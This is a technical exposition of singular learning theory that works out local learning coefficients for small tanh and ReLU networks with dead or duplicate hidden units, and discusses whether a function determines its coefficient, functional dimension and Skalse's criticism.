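At (1, 1, 0, 1), the second unit is both dead and a duplicate. Near this point, a₂ is small and K behaves like u² + v² + a₂²δ⁴. The last term has the same form as the earlier example x²y⁴, which has exponent 1/4, so λ is again 5/4.

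| (a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂) | Second unit | K behaves like | Hessian rank | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, b₂), b₂ ≠ 0, ±1 | Zero outgoing weight | s² + r² + a₂² | 3 | 3/2 | 1 |
| (1, 1, a₂, 0), a₂ ≠ 0 | Zero incoming weight | s² + r² + b₂² | 3 | 3/2 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | Both weights zero | s² + r² + a₂²b₂² | 2 | 3/2 | 2 |
| (t, 1, 1 − t, 1), t ≠ 0, 1 | Duplicate | u² + v² + δ⁴ | 2 | 5/4 | 1 |
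| (1, 1, 0, 1) | Duplicate with zero outgoing weight | u² + v² + a₂²δ⁴ | 2 | 5/4 | 1 |

At every point in the table, λ is less than 2, the value for a regular model with four weights. The rank of the Hessian doesn't determine λ, since the rank is 2 at three of the points but λ is 3/2 at one of them and 5/4 at the other two.

Duplicates have the lower coefficient because the second unit's first-order effects are the same as the first's. Any change to one unit can be offset by a change to the other, leaving only a second-order effect. Suppose both outgoing weights are 0.5 and the incoming weights move apart to 0.9 and 1.1. At x = 1, the output falls by 0.0032. With incoming weights of 0.95 and 1.05, it falls by only 0.0008, so halving the gap divides the error by four and the loss by sixteen. If the second unit is instead dead with b₂ = 2, the first unit can't offset a change to its outgoing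 weight in this way, so the effect is first-order. Raising that weight from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.096 at x = 1, and raising it to 0.05 adds half as much.

These calculations require the functions in each expansion to be linearly independent on the data. Kurumadani proves that they are if the inputs have a positive density near zero and the incoming weights of the units being compared are nonzero and differ in absolute value. The proof compares high-order Taylor coefficients, where the unit with the largest incoming weight eventually dominates.

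The coefficients can be equal when there are fewer distinct inputs. If the inputs are only −1, 0 and 1, the loss depends on the weights only through the output at x = 1, which is a₁ tanh(b₁) + a₂ tanh(b₂). The gradient of this output with respect to the weights is nonzero at every point in the table, so K is quadratic in one combination of the weights and doesn't change in the other three directions. The coefficient is therefore 1/2 at all five points.

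### From one coefficient to another at zero loss

The points with different coefficients are in the same valley. Starting from the duplicates (0.5, 1, 0.5, 1), we can move in a straight line to (1, 1, 0, 1) by shifting all the outgoing weight to the first unit. We can then move in a straight line to (1, 1, 0, 0) by shrinking the second unit's incoming weight to zero. Farrugia-Roberts uses this two-segment path to remove a duplicated unit. The network computes tanh(x) at every point on the path, so the loss is always zero.

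On the first segment, λ is 5/4 throughout, including both ends. On the second, λ is 5/4 at the start and 3/2 once b₂ is below 1, and the multiplicity rises to 2 at b₂ = 0. A simpler example is the segment from (1, 1, 0, 1) to (1, 1, 0, 2), where λ goes from 5/4 to 3/2 although only the incoming weight of a unit with zero outgoing weight changes.

The size of this difference in practice depends on the tolerance ε. The volume near the duplicates shrinks like ε^(5/4), and the volume near a dead unit with b₂ = 2 shrinks like ε^(3/2). If we replace the losses with the simplified forms in the table, the region where u² + v² + δ⁴ < ε has volume (8π/5)ε^(5/4) per unit length of the free direction, and the region where s² + r² + a₂² < ε has volume (4π/3)ε^(3/2). At ε = 10⁻⁸ the first volume is 120 times the second, so singling out the good parameters near the dead unit takes about 7 more bits than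 near the duplicates. At ε = 10⁻⁴ the ratio is only 12.

At (1, 1, 0, 0), the volume shrinks like ε^(3/2) log(1/ε), and the logarithm makes up some of the difference. At ε = 10⁻⁸, log(1/ε) is about 18, so up to constants the duplicates have only about five times as much volume as this point, even though the coefficients are still 5/4 for the duplicates and 3/2 for this point.

The change from 5/4 to 3/2 is abrupt only in the limit of small ε. At (1, 1, 0, 1.01), for example, the dead unit is almost a duplicate. The coefficient there is 3/2, but a ball around this point must have a radius below 0.01 to exclude the true duplicate nearby. In a ball of radius 0.005, the term a₂²δ⁴ stays below 10⁻¹², so at larger tolerances the loss hardly depends on a₂ and the volume shrinks like ε, as though λ were 1. The exponent of 3/2 appears only when ε is below about 10⁻¹², again ignoring constants.

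### More spare units

General formulas confirm these values and show what happens as the number of spare units grows. *Log canonical threshold of Vandermonde matrix type singularities and learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2008) derives an exact formula for the coefficient at points on the fibre of a tanh network with one input. The central step of the derivation sorts the hidden units into groups whose incoming weights are equal up to sign. Each group contributes separately to λ, as though it were a small network.

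In the two-unit network, a unit contributes 1 to λ if it is the only unit at an incoming weight that the true function uses. A spare unit at any other incoming weight, including zero, contributes 1/2. Two units that share an incoming weight used by the true function contribute 5/4 together. A dead unit therefore raises λ from 1 to 3/2, while a duplicate raises it only to 5/4.

Kurumadani gives an upper bound for more general activation functions and describes it as a shopping problem. For a tanh network with one input, one output and one true unit, suppose n spare units all have zero outgoing weight and the same incoming weight, either zero or equal to the true unit's. The buyer has a budget of n, one for each spare unit's incoming weight. Each item for sale is a new function that the spare units can add to the output, and its price is the power of the small change in incoming weight at which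 the function first appears. The buyer starts with the cheapest item, buys at most n items, and may buy a fraction of the last one. 2λ is at most the number of items bought plus 2, for the true unit's two weights.

If the network has one spare unit and its incoming weight is zero, the first new function is x. It appears in the term a₂b₂x, which has degree 1 in b₂, so it requires 1. The budget of 1 covers it fully, and 2λ = 3. If the spare unit instead copies the true unit's incoming weight, the first new function is x² tanh″(x). It appears with δ², so it requires 2. The budget covers half of it, and 2λ = 2.5. Kurumadani shows that the bound is exact in both cases. The multiplicity is 2 when the budget runs out exactly as a function is fully covered, which happens in the first case but not the second.

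For larger n, new functions appear at orders 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on when the spare units have incoming weight zero, because tanh's Taylor series contains only odd powers. When the spare units are copies, new functions appear at orders 2, 3, 4, 5 and so on. A third option is to give the spare units nonzero incoming weights that differ in absolute value from each other and from the true unit's. Each spare unit then adds a new function at first order in its own outgoing weight and raises λ by 1/2. The next table compares the three arrangements, which differ only in their incoming weights because the spare units' outgoing weights are always zero.

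| Spare units | Total weights | λ, incoming weights all different | λ, incoming weights all zero | λ, copies of the true unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3/2 | 3/2 | 5/4 |
| 3 | 8 | 5/2 | 11/6 ≈ 1.83 | 5/3 ≈ 1.67 |
| 9 | 20 | 11/2 | 5/2 | 5/2 |
| 10 | 22 | 6 | 18/7 ≈ 2.57 | 13/5 = 2.60 |

The values agree with Aoyagi's exact formula. The gap between the arrangements grows quickly with the number of spare units. With ten spare units, one network has λ = 6 and another that computes the same function has λ < 3.

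Duplicates don't always have the lower coefficient. Nine spare units cover exactly three items for both copies and dead units with zero incoming weights, because 2 + 3 + 4 and 1 + 3 + 5 both equal 9. A tenth unit covers a fifth of the next item for copies but only a seventh for the dead units, so the dead units now have the lower coefficient. Kurumadani finds that the crossover depends on the activation function and the number of outputs. For tanh networks with two outputs, it comes after four spare units instead of nine.

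### ReLU units that never fire

A ReLU unit can be dead in a way that a tanh unit cannot, because it outputs exactly zero whenever its input is negative. Consider inputs spread uniformly over the interval from −1 to 1, the truth ReLU(x) = max(0, x), and a network with two units and biases:

f_w(x) = a₁ ReLU(b₁x + c₁) + a₂ ReLU(b₂x + c₂)

Suppose the first unit computes the true function, ReLU(x), with a₁ = b₁ = 1 and c₁ = 0, and the second unit has a₂ = 0 and b₂ = 1. The two parameters differ only in the second unit's bias, which is c₂ = −2 in one and c₂ = −0.5 in the other. Both compute ReLU(x) at every real x, whether or not x occurs in the data.

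The loss is no longer analytic, because moving a kink can change it by a multiple of a cubed absolute value such as |k|³, which has no Taylor series at zero. The theorems that guarantee the volume law for analytic losses therefore don't apply, but the volume is still well defined and we can find its exponent directly.

The first unit computes the true function, and its output depends on two numbers, the slope p = a₁b₁ and the position of the kink k = −c₁/b₁. The third direction in its weights is the rescaling symmetry, which leaves the output unchanged. For inputs beyond both 0 and the kink, the error is (p − 1)x − pk. Since x and a constant are independent functions on the positive inputs, the loss behaves like (p − 1)² + k². Inputs between 0 and the kink add only a term of order |k|³, which is negligible beside k². The first unit therefore contributes 1 to λ.

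With c₂ = −2, the second unit's input is x − 2, which is at most −1 on the data. Small changes to the unit's three weights keep this input negative, so the unit still outputs zero and the network's output on the data doesn't change. The coefficient is λ = 1. It would also be 1 if a₂ were nonzero, though the network would then differ from ReLU(x) on inputs above 2.

With c₂ = −0.5, the second unit fires when x is above 0.5. Its outgoing weight a₂ is zero, so it doesn't affect the output, but a small change to a₂ adds a₂ ReLU(x − 0.5), which has a kink at 0.5. Changes to the first unit's slope and kink can't reproduce this kink. The loss behaves like (p − 1)² + k² + a₂², so λ = 3/2. At ε = 10⁻⁸, the volumes near the two parameters differ by a factor of about 10,000, up to constants.

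As c₂ increases from −2 to 0 along a line of zero loss, the local learning coefficient takes all its possible values. It is 1 up to and including c₂ = −1, and 3/2 between −1 and 0. At −1 the unit is at the threshold of activating, but the coefficient is still 1 because about half of the neighbouring parameters keep the unit inactive, and these make up most of the volume.

At c₂ = 0 the second unit becomes a duplicate of the first, and the coefficient drops to 4/3, compared with 5/4 for the tanh network. Suppose that the two units have slopes p₁ and p₂ that sum to 1, and that their kinks are a distance |δ| apart with a weighted average position of 0. The network then matches ReLU(x) except between the kinks, where its error is a triangle with height p₁p₂|δ| and base |δ|. The mean squared error is therefore proportional to p₁²p₂²|δ|³. Near the dead duplicate, p₁ is close to 1 and p₂ is small,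 which leaves the factors p₂² and |δ|³. Their exponents are 1/2 and 1/3, and the smaller one gives λ = 1 + 1/3. Separating duplicate ReLU units produces an error of order |δ| on a fraction of inputs proportional to |δ|, whereas separating duplicate tanh units produces an error of order δ² on most inputs and hence a loss of order δ⁴.

### Dead units with no effect on the coefficient

A dead unit doesn't always change the coefficient. Carroll discusses the network ReLU(w₁x) + ReLU(w₂x), whose outgoing weights are fixed at 1, where the true function is ReLU(x). The fibre is the line segment where w₁ + w₂ = 1 and neither weight is negative. At the ends, (0, 1) and (1, 0), one unit is dead, but the volumes show that the coefficient is the same there as on the rest of the segment. Carroll expects it to be lower at the ends, reasoning that a network with one active unit is simpler, and points out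 that the low-loss region is slightly wider there.

If the inputs are symmetric around zero, then up to a constant factor the loss is

- (w₁ + w₂ − 1)² when neither weight is negative
- w₁² + (w₂ − 1)² when w₁ is negative and w₂ is positive

At an interior point such as (0.5, 0.5), the region where K < ε is a strip along the segment with area proportional to √ε, so λ = 1/2. In a small disc around (0, 1), half of the strip remains, on the side where w₁ is positive. On the other side, the second formula gives half a disc of radius √ε, with area πε/2. As ε shrinks, this area becomes negligible next to that of the half strip, so the total is again proportional to √ε and λ is also 1/2 at (0, 1).

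| | Around (0.5, 0.5) | Around (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Area where K < 10⁻⁶, in a disc of radius 0.1 | 0.000283 | 0.000143 |
| Area where K < 10⁻⁸, in the same disc | 0.0000283 | 0.0000142 |
| λ | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The extra width that Carroll noticed accounts for only about 1% of the area around (0, 1) at ε = 10⁻⁶. The parameter with the dead unit has about half as much good volume around it as the one in the middle. A dead unit lowers the coefficient when it leaves weights that can change without changing the function, as with the silent ReLU unit in the previous example. Here the dead unit's only adjustable weight is w₁, and changing it alone, even slightly, changes the function.

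Although λ is 1/2 at both points, no exact symmetry connects them. A symmetry would carry the fibre near one parameter onto the fibre near the other. The fibre extends in both directions from (0.5, 0.5) but stops at (0, 1), and no continuous invertible map can send an interior point of a line segment to an endpoint.

The tanh network has similar examples. The coefficient is 5/4 both at (0.5, 1, 0.5, 1), where the fibre is a single line, and at (1, 1, 0, 1), where two lines cross, so no symmetry connects these points. The coefficient is 3/2 at both (1, 1, 0, 2) and (1, 1, 0, 3). The fibre is a single line at each of them, so its shape does not rule out a symmetry. But parameters connected by a symmetry must have neighbours that compute the same functions, so their first-order changes must match too. At (1, 1, 0, 2) these changes are combinations of tanh(x), x tanh′(x) and tanh(2x). At (1,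 1, 0, 3), tanh(3x) replaces tanh(2x). Since tanh(3x) is not a combination of the other three functions, no symmetry connects these points either.

In suitable coordinates, the loss near each of these last two points is exactly a sum of three squares. A smooth change of variables can therefore match the losses even though the underlying functions differ. The coefficient depends only on the loss, so it is the same at both points.

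## When does the function determine the coefficient?

A function determines the coefficient λ if exact symmetries connect all the parameters that compute it. In a tanh network with one hidden layer, this happens whenever the function needs every hidden unit, and λ is then half the number of weights. If the function needs fewer hidden units than the network has, λ can vary among the parameters that compute it, although in some networks it doesn't. Results for ReLU networks are less complete.

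### Functions that need every hidden unit

Take the tanh network with one input, h hidden units and 3h + 1 weights. Farrugia-Roberts calls a parameter reducible if it meets at least one of three conditions:

- a hidden unit has a zero outgoing weight, a_i = 0
- a hidden unit has a zero incoming weight, b_i = 0
- two hidden units have the same incoming weight and bias up to sign, (b_i, c_i) = ±(b_j, c_j)

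Each condition makes a unit unnecessary, because we can delete it, absorb it into the output bias or merge it with another unit. Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that no other condition does this, so a parameter is reducible exactly when a network with fewer hidden units can compute its function. He also proved that if two irreducible parameters compute the same function, exchanges and sign flips turn one into the other. In both results, functions are the same if they agree at every real input, and tanh networks that agree on an interval agree everywhere. The output bias matters because without it, a unit with b_i = 0 might be the network's only source of a constant term.

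We can recover the weights from the function by extending it to complex numbers and finding its poles, the points where it becomes infinite. The poles of tanh(z) are the odd multiples of iπ/2. If we flip signs so that b is positive, the poles of a tanh(bx + c) nearest to the real axis are at x = −c/b ± iπ/(2b), with residue a/b. The poles of the whole function nearest to the axis therefore belong to the units with the largest b. Their height gives b, their horizontal position then gives c, and their residue gives a. For example, 2 tanh(3x + 1) has a pole at −1/3 + iπ/6 with residue 2/3, so b = 3, c = 1 and a = 2. We then subtract these units and repeat until only the constant d remains.

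If each function comes from only one choice of weights, the function determines λ, but λ may not equal half the number of weights. In the one-weight model f_w(x) = w³x, every function has exactly one parameter, yet λ is 1/2 when w is nonzero and 1/6 at w = 0, where the loss behaves like w⁶. To rule out such cases, we need the Fisher information matrix. For a network with Gaussian noise, each entry of this matrix is proportional to the average product of the output's derivatives with respect to two weights. The matrix is singular when moving the weights in some direction leaves the function unchanged to first order.

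Fukumizu's *Active Learning in Multilayer Perceptrons* states that the matrix is singular if and only if the parameter meets one of the three conditions above. The full proof appeared in 1996. The theorem covers networks with logistic hidden units, output biases, Gaussian noise and any number of inputs and outputs. It assumes that the input density is continuous and positive everywhere. The theorem also holds for tanh networks because the logistic function is (1 + tanh(t/2))/2, so an invertible linear change of weights converts one kind of network into the other.

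Fukumizu's proof also uses poles. The derivatives of a tanh(bx + c) with respect to b and c are ax tanh′(bx + c) and a tanh′(bx + c), which have double poles where tanh(bx + c) has simple ones. A combination of them with real coefficients β and γ is a(βx + γ) tanh′(bx + c), and its double pole at p has a coefficient proportional to a(βp + γ). Since p is not real, this is zero only if β and γ are both zero.

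Together, the two theorems show that a function determines the coefficient if it needs all h units. No parameter on its fibre is reducible, because a reducible parameter's function needs fewer units. The fibre therefore consists of 2^h × h! isolated points, all related by exact symmetries. If the function is also the truth, the Hessian of K at each point is the Fisher matrix, which is positive definite. The loss is then quadratic in every direction, so λ = d/2 and m = 1, where d = 3h + 1 is the number of weights.

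The function determines λ here, but very different functions can have the same λ. With two hidden units, λ is 7/2 for tanh(x) + tanh(2x), for 50 tanh(9x − 4) − tanh(x), and for every other function that needs both units. This includes tanh(x) + 0.01 tanh(2x), which is almost a one-unit function. λ also depends on the architecture. In a network with one hidden unit, tanh(x) has λ = 2, but in a two-unit network all of its parameters are reducible.

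Deeper tanh networks have a weaker guarantee. Charles Fefferman and Scott Markel proved in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output* that two networks with the same output have the same weights, up to exchanging hidden units and flipping signs, if both satisfy certain generic conditions. For example, no bias can be zero, and the ratios of certain weights can't be fractions with small denominators. Because both networks must satisfy the conditions, the theorem doesn't rule out a network that breaks them, computes the same function and has a different λ. For one hidden layer, Sussmann's theorem rules out such a network, because irreducibility depends only on whether the network has more units than the function needs.

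### Functions that leave units spare

When a function needs fewer than h units, Farrugia-Roberts describes its fibre as a union of simple pieces, each corresponding to a way of sorting the hidden units into groups. One group may contain constant units, whose outputs combine with the output bias. Each unit that the function needs has a group of copies, whose outgoing weights sum to the required weight. Any remaining groups contain units with the same incoming weight and bias whose outgoing weights sum to zero, as in 3 tanh(5x) − 3 tanh(5x). A unit with zero outgoing weight forms such a group by itself.

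*Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons* (Fukumizu and Amari, 1999) gives the dimensions of these pieces for a network with one spare unit and L inputs. We can work out the coefficients using the rules from earlier sections. Suppose the function needs one unit, the network has two units and an output bias, and the inputs fill an open region.

| Spare unit | Dimension of the fibre | λ | λ for L = 1 | λ for L = 2 | λ for L = 10 |
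|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero outgoing weight | L + 1 | (L + 4)/2 | 5/2 | 3 | 7 |
| Zero incoming weights | 2 | (2L + 3)/2 | 5/2 | 7/2 | 23/2 |
| Duplicate | 1 | (3L + 7)/4 | 5/2 | 13/4 | 37/4 |

The necessary unit and the output bias together have L + 3 parameters, which contribute (L + 3)/2 in every row. A spare unit with a zero outgoing weight adds 1/2, because only that weight has a first-order effect. A spare unit with zero incoming weights adds L/2, because changing each of those L weights adds a new linear function to the output. A duplicate of the necessary unit adds (L + 1)/4, because the L + 1 differences between the two units' incoming weights and biases enter the loss at fourth order.

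With one input, all three values are 5/2. The coefficient is also 5/2 where the pieces cross, although the multiplicity rises to 2. So all parameters that compute tanh(x) in this network have the same λ, even though the function leaves a unit spare. The two-unit network of the previous section gave both 3/2 and 5/4 because it had no biases, so its duplicates had only one fourth-order difference instead of two. With two or more inputs, λ varies along the fibre even when the network has biases. Spare units are therefore necessary but not sufficient for λ to vary in these networks.

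The table also shows that a larger fibre doesn't always mean a lower coefficient. Duplicates have the smallest fibre, a line, but with ten inputs they have a lower coefficient than a unit with zero incoming weights, whose fibre is a surface.

Farrugia-Roberts proves that the fibre of any reducible parameter is connected by paths made of straight segments. In an irreducible network, the exchanged and sign-flipped copies are isolated. A single spare unit connects them all by serving as temporary storage. To move unit 1's role to an idle unit 2, we copy unit 1's incoming weight and bias to unit 2, gradually transfer the outgoing weight, and then set unit 1's incoming weight and bias to zero. The function stays the same throughout. Three moves exchange two active units, and two moves flip a unit's signs.

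If at least half of the hidden units are spare, seven segments are enough to connect any two parameters on the fibre, however large the network is, because all the units can move at once. Segments 1, 3, 5 and 7 shift outgoing weights between matching units, and segments 2, 4 and 6 change the incoming weights and biases of units with zero outgoing weights. With fewer spare units, some rearrangements need more segments because the units can't all move at the same time.

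λ can change along a connected path of parameters that all compute the same function. On the previous section's zero-loss path from duplicate units to a dead unit, it rose from 5/4 to 3/2. Since λ takes only a few separate values, it can change only by jumping, and it can drop suddenly at special points. This is possible because λ depends on what neighbouring parameters compute, which can vary along the path even though the function on the path stays the same.

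The fibre doesn't have to be connected for λ to be constant, either. *Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU Neural Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues, 2022) shows that |x| has a disconnected fibre in a ReLU network with two hidden units and a ReLU on the output. One hidden unit has to compute the left half of the function and the other the right half, and no path in the fibre swaps their roles. But exchanging and rescaling the units turns any parameter on this fibre into any other, so λ is the same at all of them.

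All of this assumes that the shared function is the truth, or that the loss measures distance from that function. Otherwise, the coefficient may exist on only part of a fibre. Fukumizu and Amari take the best function that a smaller network can find for some data, and split one of its units into duplicates with shares t and 1 − t of the outgoing weight. Every t gives the same function and loss. They define a matrix from the remaining errors and the curvature of tanh. If the matrix is positive definite, the parameters with t between 0 and 1 are local minima and the others on the line are saddle points. If it is negative definite, those with t between 0 and 1 are saddle points and the others are local minima. If it has eigenvalues of both signs, every point on the line is a saddle point.

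At a saddle point, some neighbours have lower loss, so the local learning coefficient is undefined. At the local minima, the loss is quadratic in every direction except along the line, so λ = (d − 1)/2. For the two-unit network without biases, λ is 3/2, compared with 5/4 for duplicates when the function they compute is the true one.

### ReLU networks

For ReLU networks, the counterpart of Sussmann's theorem covers only some parameters of each architecture. *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks* (Phuong and Lampert, 2020) proves that every architecture in which no layer is wider than the one before has parameters that the function determines up to exchanging and rescaling units. The proof compares these parameters only with "general" networks, a class that excludes a zero-volume set of parameters, so the result has the same gap as the theorem for deep tanh networks.

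A hidden symmetry is a way to change a network's weights without changing its function, other than by exchanging neurons or rescaling weights. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, proved that when every hidden layer is at least as wide as the input, a set of parameters with positive volume has no hidden symmetries. Whether such a set exists remained open for some architectures that first widen and then become narrower than the input.

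Hidden symmetries can arise in several ways, of which Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick describe four:

- A unit stays inactive on every input, even after small changes to its weights.
- Two units in adjacent layers are never active together, so the weight between them has no effect.
- A later unit outputs zero over a region and erases the details that earlier layers computed there.
- The outputs of a layer lie in a lower-dimensional flat subspace, so a unit in the next layer can tilt its boundary around that subspace without changing its output.

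Functional dimension counts the independent ways in which small changes to the weights can change the network's function, to first order. To compute it, we differentiate the network's outputs on a finite set of inputs with respect to all the weights, find the rank of the resulting matrix, and take the highest rank over all such sets. Each hidden unit can be rescaled without changing the function, which removes one dimension, so a network with two hidden units and seven weights has a functional dimension of at most 5.

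Grigsby and colleagues prove that functional dimension can vary along a fibre. Their example has one input, two hidden units and one output, with a ReLU on the output as well. Two of its parameters compute ReLU(x + 1):

A: ReLU(ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) + 1)

B: ReLU(ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(−x − 2))

At A, one hidden unit is active for positive inputs and the other for negative ones. Small changes to the weights can alter the output's slope and height independently on each side of zero, so the functional dimension is at least 4. At B, the unit ReLU(−x − 2) is active only below −2, where the output ReLU outputs zero, so small changes to the unit's weights have no effect on the function. Only the slope and height of the line above −1 can vary smoothly, so the functional dimension is 2.

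The local learning coefficients differ too. Suppose the inputs fill the interval from −3 to 1. At A, the loss is quadratic in the two slopes and two heights. It doesn't change along the three remaining directions, two of which are rescalings and one of which moves both kinks together while the output unit's bias compensates, so λ = 2. At B, raising the output unit's bias above zero adds a small plateau between −2 and −1, but lowering it does not. The half of the neighbourhood with a lower bias dominates the volume, and there the loss is quadratic in only two quantities, so λ = 1.

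In both cases λ is half the functional dimension, but this isn't always true. Suppose the loss is analytic and the functional dimension at w, measured on inputs from the data distribution, is r. In suitable coordinates, K is a sum of r squares plus a nonnegative remainder that depends only on the other d − r variables. The squares contribute r/2 to λ, and the remainder contributes a positive amount unless it is zero throughout a neighbourhood. So λ is at least r/2, with equality exactly when the fibre near w is a smooth surface of dimension d − r.

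The tanh network without biases has four parameters, so d = 4. At (1, 1, 0, 2), where one unit is dead, r is 3 and the fibre is a line. Its dimension equals d − r, so λ = r/2 = 3/2. At (0.5, 1, 0.5, 1), where the two units are duplicates, the fibre is also a line, but r is 2. λ = r/2 would require a fibre of dimension d − r = 2, and λ is 5/4 instead of 1. For ReLU networks, λ = r/2 wherever the functional dimension is constant in a neighbourhood of w, as long as the data cover the inputs needed to measure it.

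Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick estimated how often random networks reach the highest possible functional dimension. They initialised 5,000 networks of each architecture in the usual way, with as many inputs as units per hidden layer. With three hidden layers, 25% of the networks reached the maximum at width 5, 48% at width 10 and 66% at width 15. With five hidden layers, the shares were 1%, 3% and 5%. The true shares may be higher, because they sampled a finite set of inputs, which can only underestimate the functional dimension. When they kept the number of inputs at 5, widening the hidden layers slightly lowered the share.

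### The measure-zero objection

Reducible tanh parameters have zero volume in parameter space, because each of the three conditions is an exact equation between weights, so one could object that they are too rare to matter. A network whose weights are drawn from any continuous distribution is irreducible with probability 1. If we take that network's function as the truth, then λ = d/2 at every parameter on the fibre.

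The variation described above is therefore absent for a typical function of the architecture, but the functions that people train networks to compute need not be typical. If the true function needs fewer units than the network has, every parameter that computes it exactly is reducible, and the relevant comparison is between these parameters. λ depends on the region around them. Their own volume is zero, but so is the volume of the isolated points in an irreducible fibre, so it doesn't distinguish the two cases. Farrugia-Roberts adds that learning doesn't choose parameters at random and may favour simpler solutions.

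A trained network will rarely satisfy the equations exactly, but it can come close. Consider tanh(x) + 0.01 tanh(2x) in the two-unit network without biases, at (1, 1, 0.01, 2). This parameter is irreducible, so λ = 2. But changing the second unit's incoming weight by q changes the output by only about 0.01q times a fixed function, so the loss behaves like

s² + r² + p² + (0.01q)²

where s, r and p are the changes in the other three weights. Suppose that q can range from −0.1 to 0.1. At ε = 10⁻⁴, the last term is at most a hundredth of the tolerance, and the volume shrinks with an exponent of about 1.5, as it does for a dead unit. The exponent is still 1.55 at 10⁻⁵, and it reaches 2 only at 10⁻⁶.

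Bayesian learning on n data points weights each parameter by roughly e^(−nK), so it hardly distinguishes losses that differ by much less than 1/n. The limiting value of 2 would therefore apply here only with about a million data points or more. With fewer, the network behaves like one with a dead unit, although its exact coefficient is the same as that of any other irreducible parameter.

Fukumizu built this dependence on the amount of data into a pruning method. His technique for choosing training examples requires an invertible Fisher matrix, so it removes or merges hidden units during training. It does this whenever the change in mean squared output would be less than A/N, where N is the number of examples and A is a constant. The threshold falls as N grows, so units with smaller contributions are kept.

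Determining how close a network is to a reducible one can be hard. *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (2023) defines the proximate rank of a parameter as the smallest number of hidden units needed by any parameter whose weights each differ from the original's by at most a small amount. A greedy algorithm gives an upper bound on this rank, but deciding whether the rank is at most a given number is NP-complete, so no efficient method works in every case unless P = NP.

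For ReLU networks, the objection fails even by its own standard. In the previous section's example with inputs between −1 and 1, the second unit outputs zero on every input when b₂ is near 1 and c₂ is near −2, whatever its outgoing weight. The set of such parameters has positive volume, so a random network can have one of them. When the first unit is near ReLU(x), each of these parameters has λ = 1. But another parameter with λ = 3/2 gives the same function on the data, with the second unit active and its outgoing weight equal to zero.

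## Can a coefficient be assigned to the function itself?

We can assign a coefficient to a function once we fix the architecture and the data distribution. The natural choice is the smallest λ at any parameter that computes the function, which we can call the function-level coefficient. In the two-unit tanh network without biases, the parameters that compute tanh(x) have λ = 5/4 or λ = 3/2, so the function-level coefficient of tanh(x) is 5/4. This coefficient doesn't depend on which of those parameters we pick, but it still depends on the architecture and the data. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about what this dependence means for the link between λ and simplicity.

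### Why take the minimum?

The smallest λ determines how fast the total volume of parameters that nearly compute the function shrinks as the allowed excess loss decreases. Let K_f(w) be the excess loss at w when f is the truth, and let V_f(ε) be the volume of all permitted parameters where K_f is below ε. If the permitted region is closed and bounded, we can apply Lin's result that a region's exponent is the smallest exponent in it. The proof in terms of volumes has four steps.

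1. Around each parameter on the fibre of f, choose a ball small enough that the volume inside it follows the volume law with that parameter's own λ and m.
2. Finitely many of these balls cover the fibre, because the fibre is closed and bounded.
3. Outside the balls, K_f stays above some positive number. Once ε is below that number, every parameter that counts towards V_f(ε) lies in one of the balls.
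4. If there are N balls, V_f(ε) is at least the largest of the N volumes and at most N times the largest.

For small ε, a ball with the smallest λ and, if several tie, the largest m has the largest volume, so V_f(ε) follows the volume law with that λ and m. When f is the truth, this λ is also Watanabe's global learning coefficient for the model, so his formulas for Bayesian learning use the function-level coefficient. If the truth is tanh(x), the expected excess prediction error in the two-unit network is about 1.25/n, even though some parameters that compute tanh(x) have λ = 3/2. The posterior probability near those parameters, relative to the duplicates, falls like n^(−1/4), a factor of about 1/32 with a million data points.

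The λ of a single network is only an upper bound on the function-level coefficient. Lau and colleagues had this problem when they compared their estimates for deep linear networks with a theoretical formula. The formula gives the minimum over all optimal parameters, but they estimated λ at one parameter chosen at random. They expected the two values to be close but didn't know whether they were.

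Some functions have no coefficient because their fibre is empty. For example, no finite weights make the two-unit network compute x tanh′(x) exactly. The network can approximate this function as closely as we like, using outgoing weights 1/h and −1/h and incoming weights 1 + h and 1, with h small enough. If the weights have to stay within fixed bounds, it can't get arbitrarily close.

### What still depends on the architecture and the data

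Within one architecture, the function-level coefficient can rank functions sensibly. In the two-unit network without biases, λ is 2 for tanh(x) + tanh(2x), which needs both units, and 5/4 for tanh(x), which needs one.

A network can compute the zero function without any hidden units. To find the function's coefficient, suppose the incoming weights b₁ and b₂ are near zero and the outgoing weights a₁ and a₂ are nonzero and differ in absolute value. The leading term of the output is px, where p = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂. When p is zero, the next term is proportional to b₂³x³. The loss therefore behaves like p² + b₂⁶, so λ = 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. Aoyagi's exact formula confirms that this is the minimum over the fibre.

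We can express these differences in bits. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) studies codes that first specify a distribution from the model and then use it to encode n data points. With a suitable code, the message exceeds the length of one based on the true distribution by λ log n − (m − 1) log log n, plus a term that stays bounded as n grows. For a regular model, a grid of parameters with spacing proportional to 1/√n is enough, and specifying a point on it takes about (d/2) log n bits. A singular model needs fewer code words because each one can cover a larger region of parameters.

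| Function | Units needed | λ when inputs fill an interval | λ log₂ n for a million data points | λ when inputs are −1, 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh(x) + tanh(2x) | 2 | 2 | 39.9 bits | 1/2 |
| tanh(x) | 1 | 5/4 | 24.9 bits | 1/2 |
| 0 | 0 | 2/3 | 13.3 bits | 1/2 |

The last column shows how much the ranking depends on the data. With only three inputs, the loss again depends only on the output at x = 1, so all three functions have the same coefficient.

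The values also depend on the architecture. For tanh(x), the function-level coefficient is 1 in a network with one unit and no biases, 5/4 with two units and 5/3 with four. Adding hidden and output biases to the two-unit network raises it to 5/2. A statement such as "tanh(x) has coefficient 5/4" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the network and the inputs.

### Skalse's criticism

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), Joar Skalse objected to using λ to explain why neural networks generalise. Introductions to the theory had linked low λ with simple functions, and simple functions with good predictions on new data. Skalse argued that the mathematics doesn't establish the first link. Which functions a Bayesian learner favours depends on its prior over parameters and on the map from parameters to functions. Watanabe's theorems hold for a very wide range of priors and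 maps, so they can't by themselves show that a learner favours the functions people would call simple.

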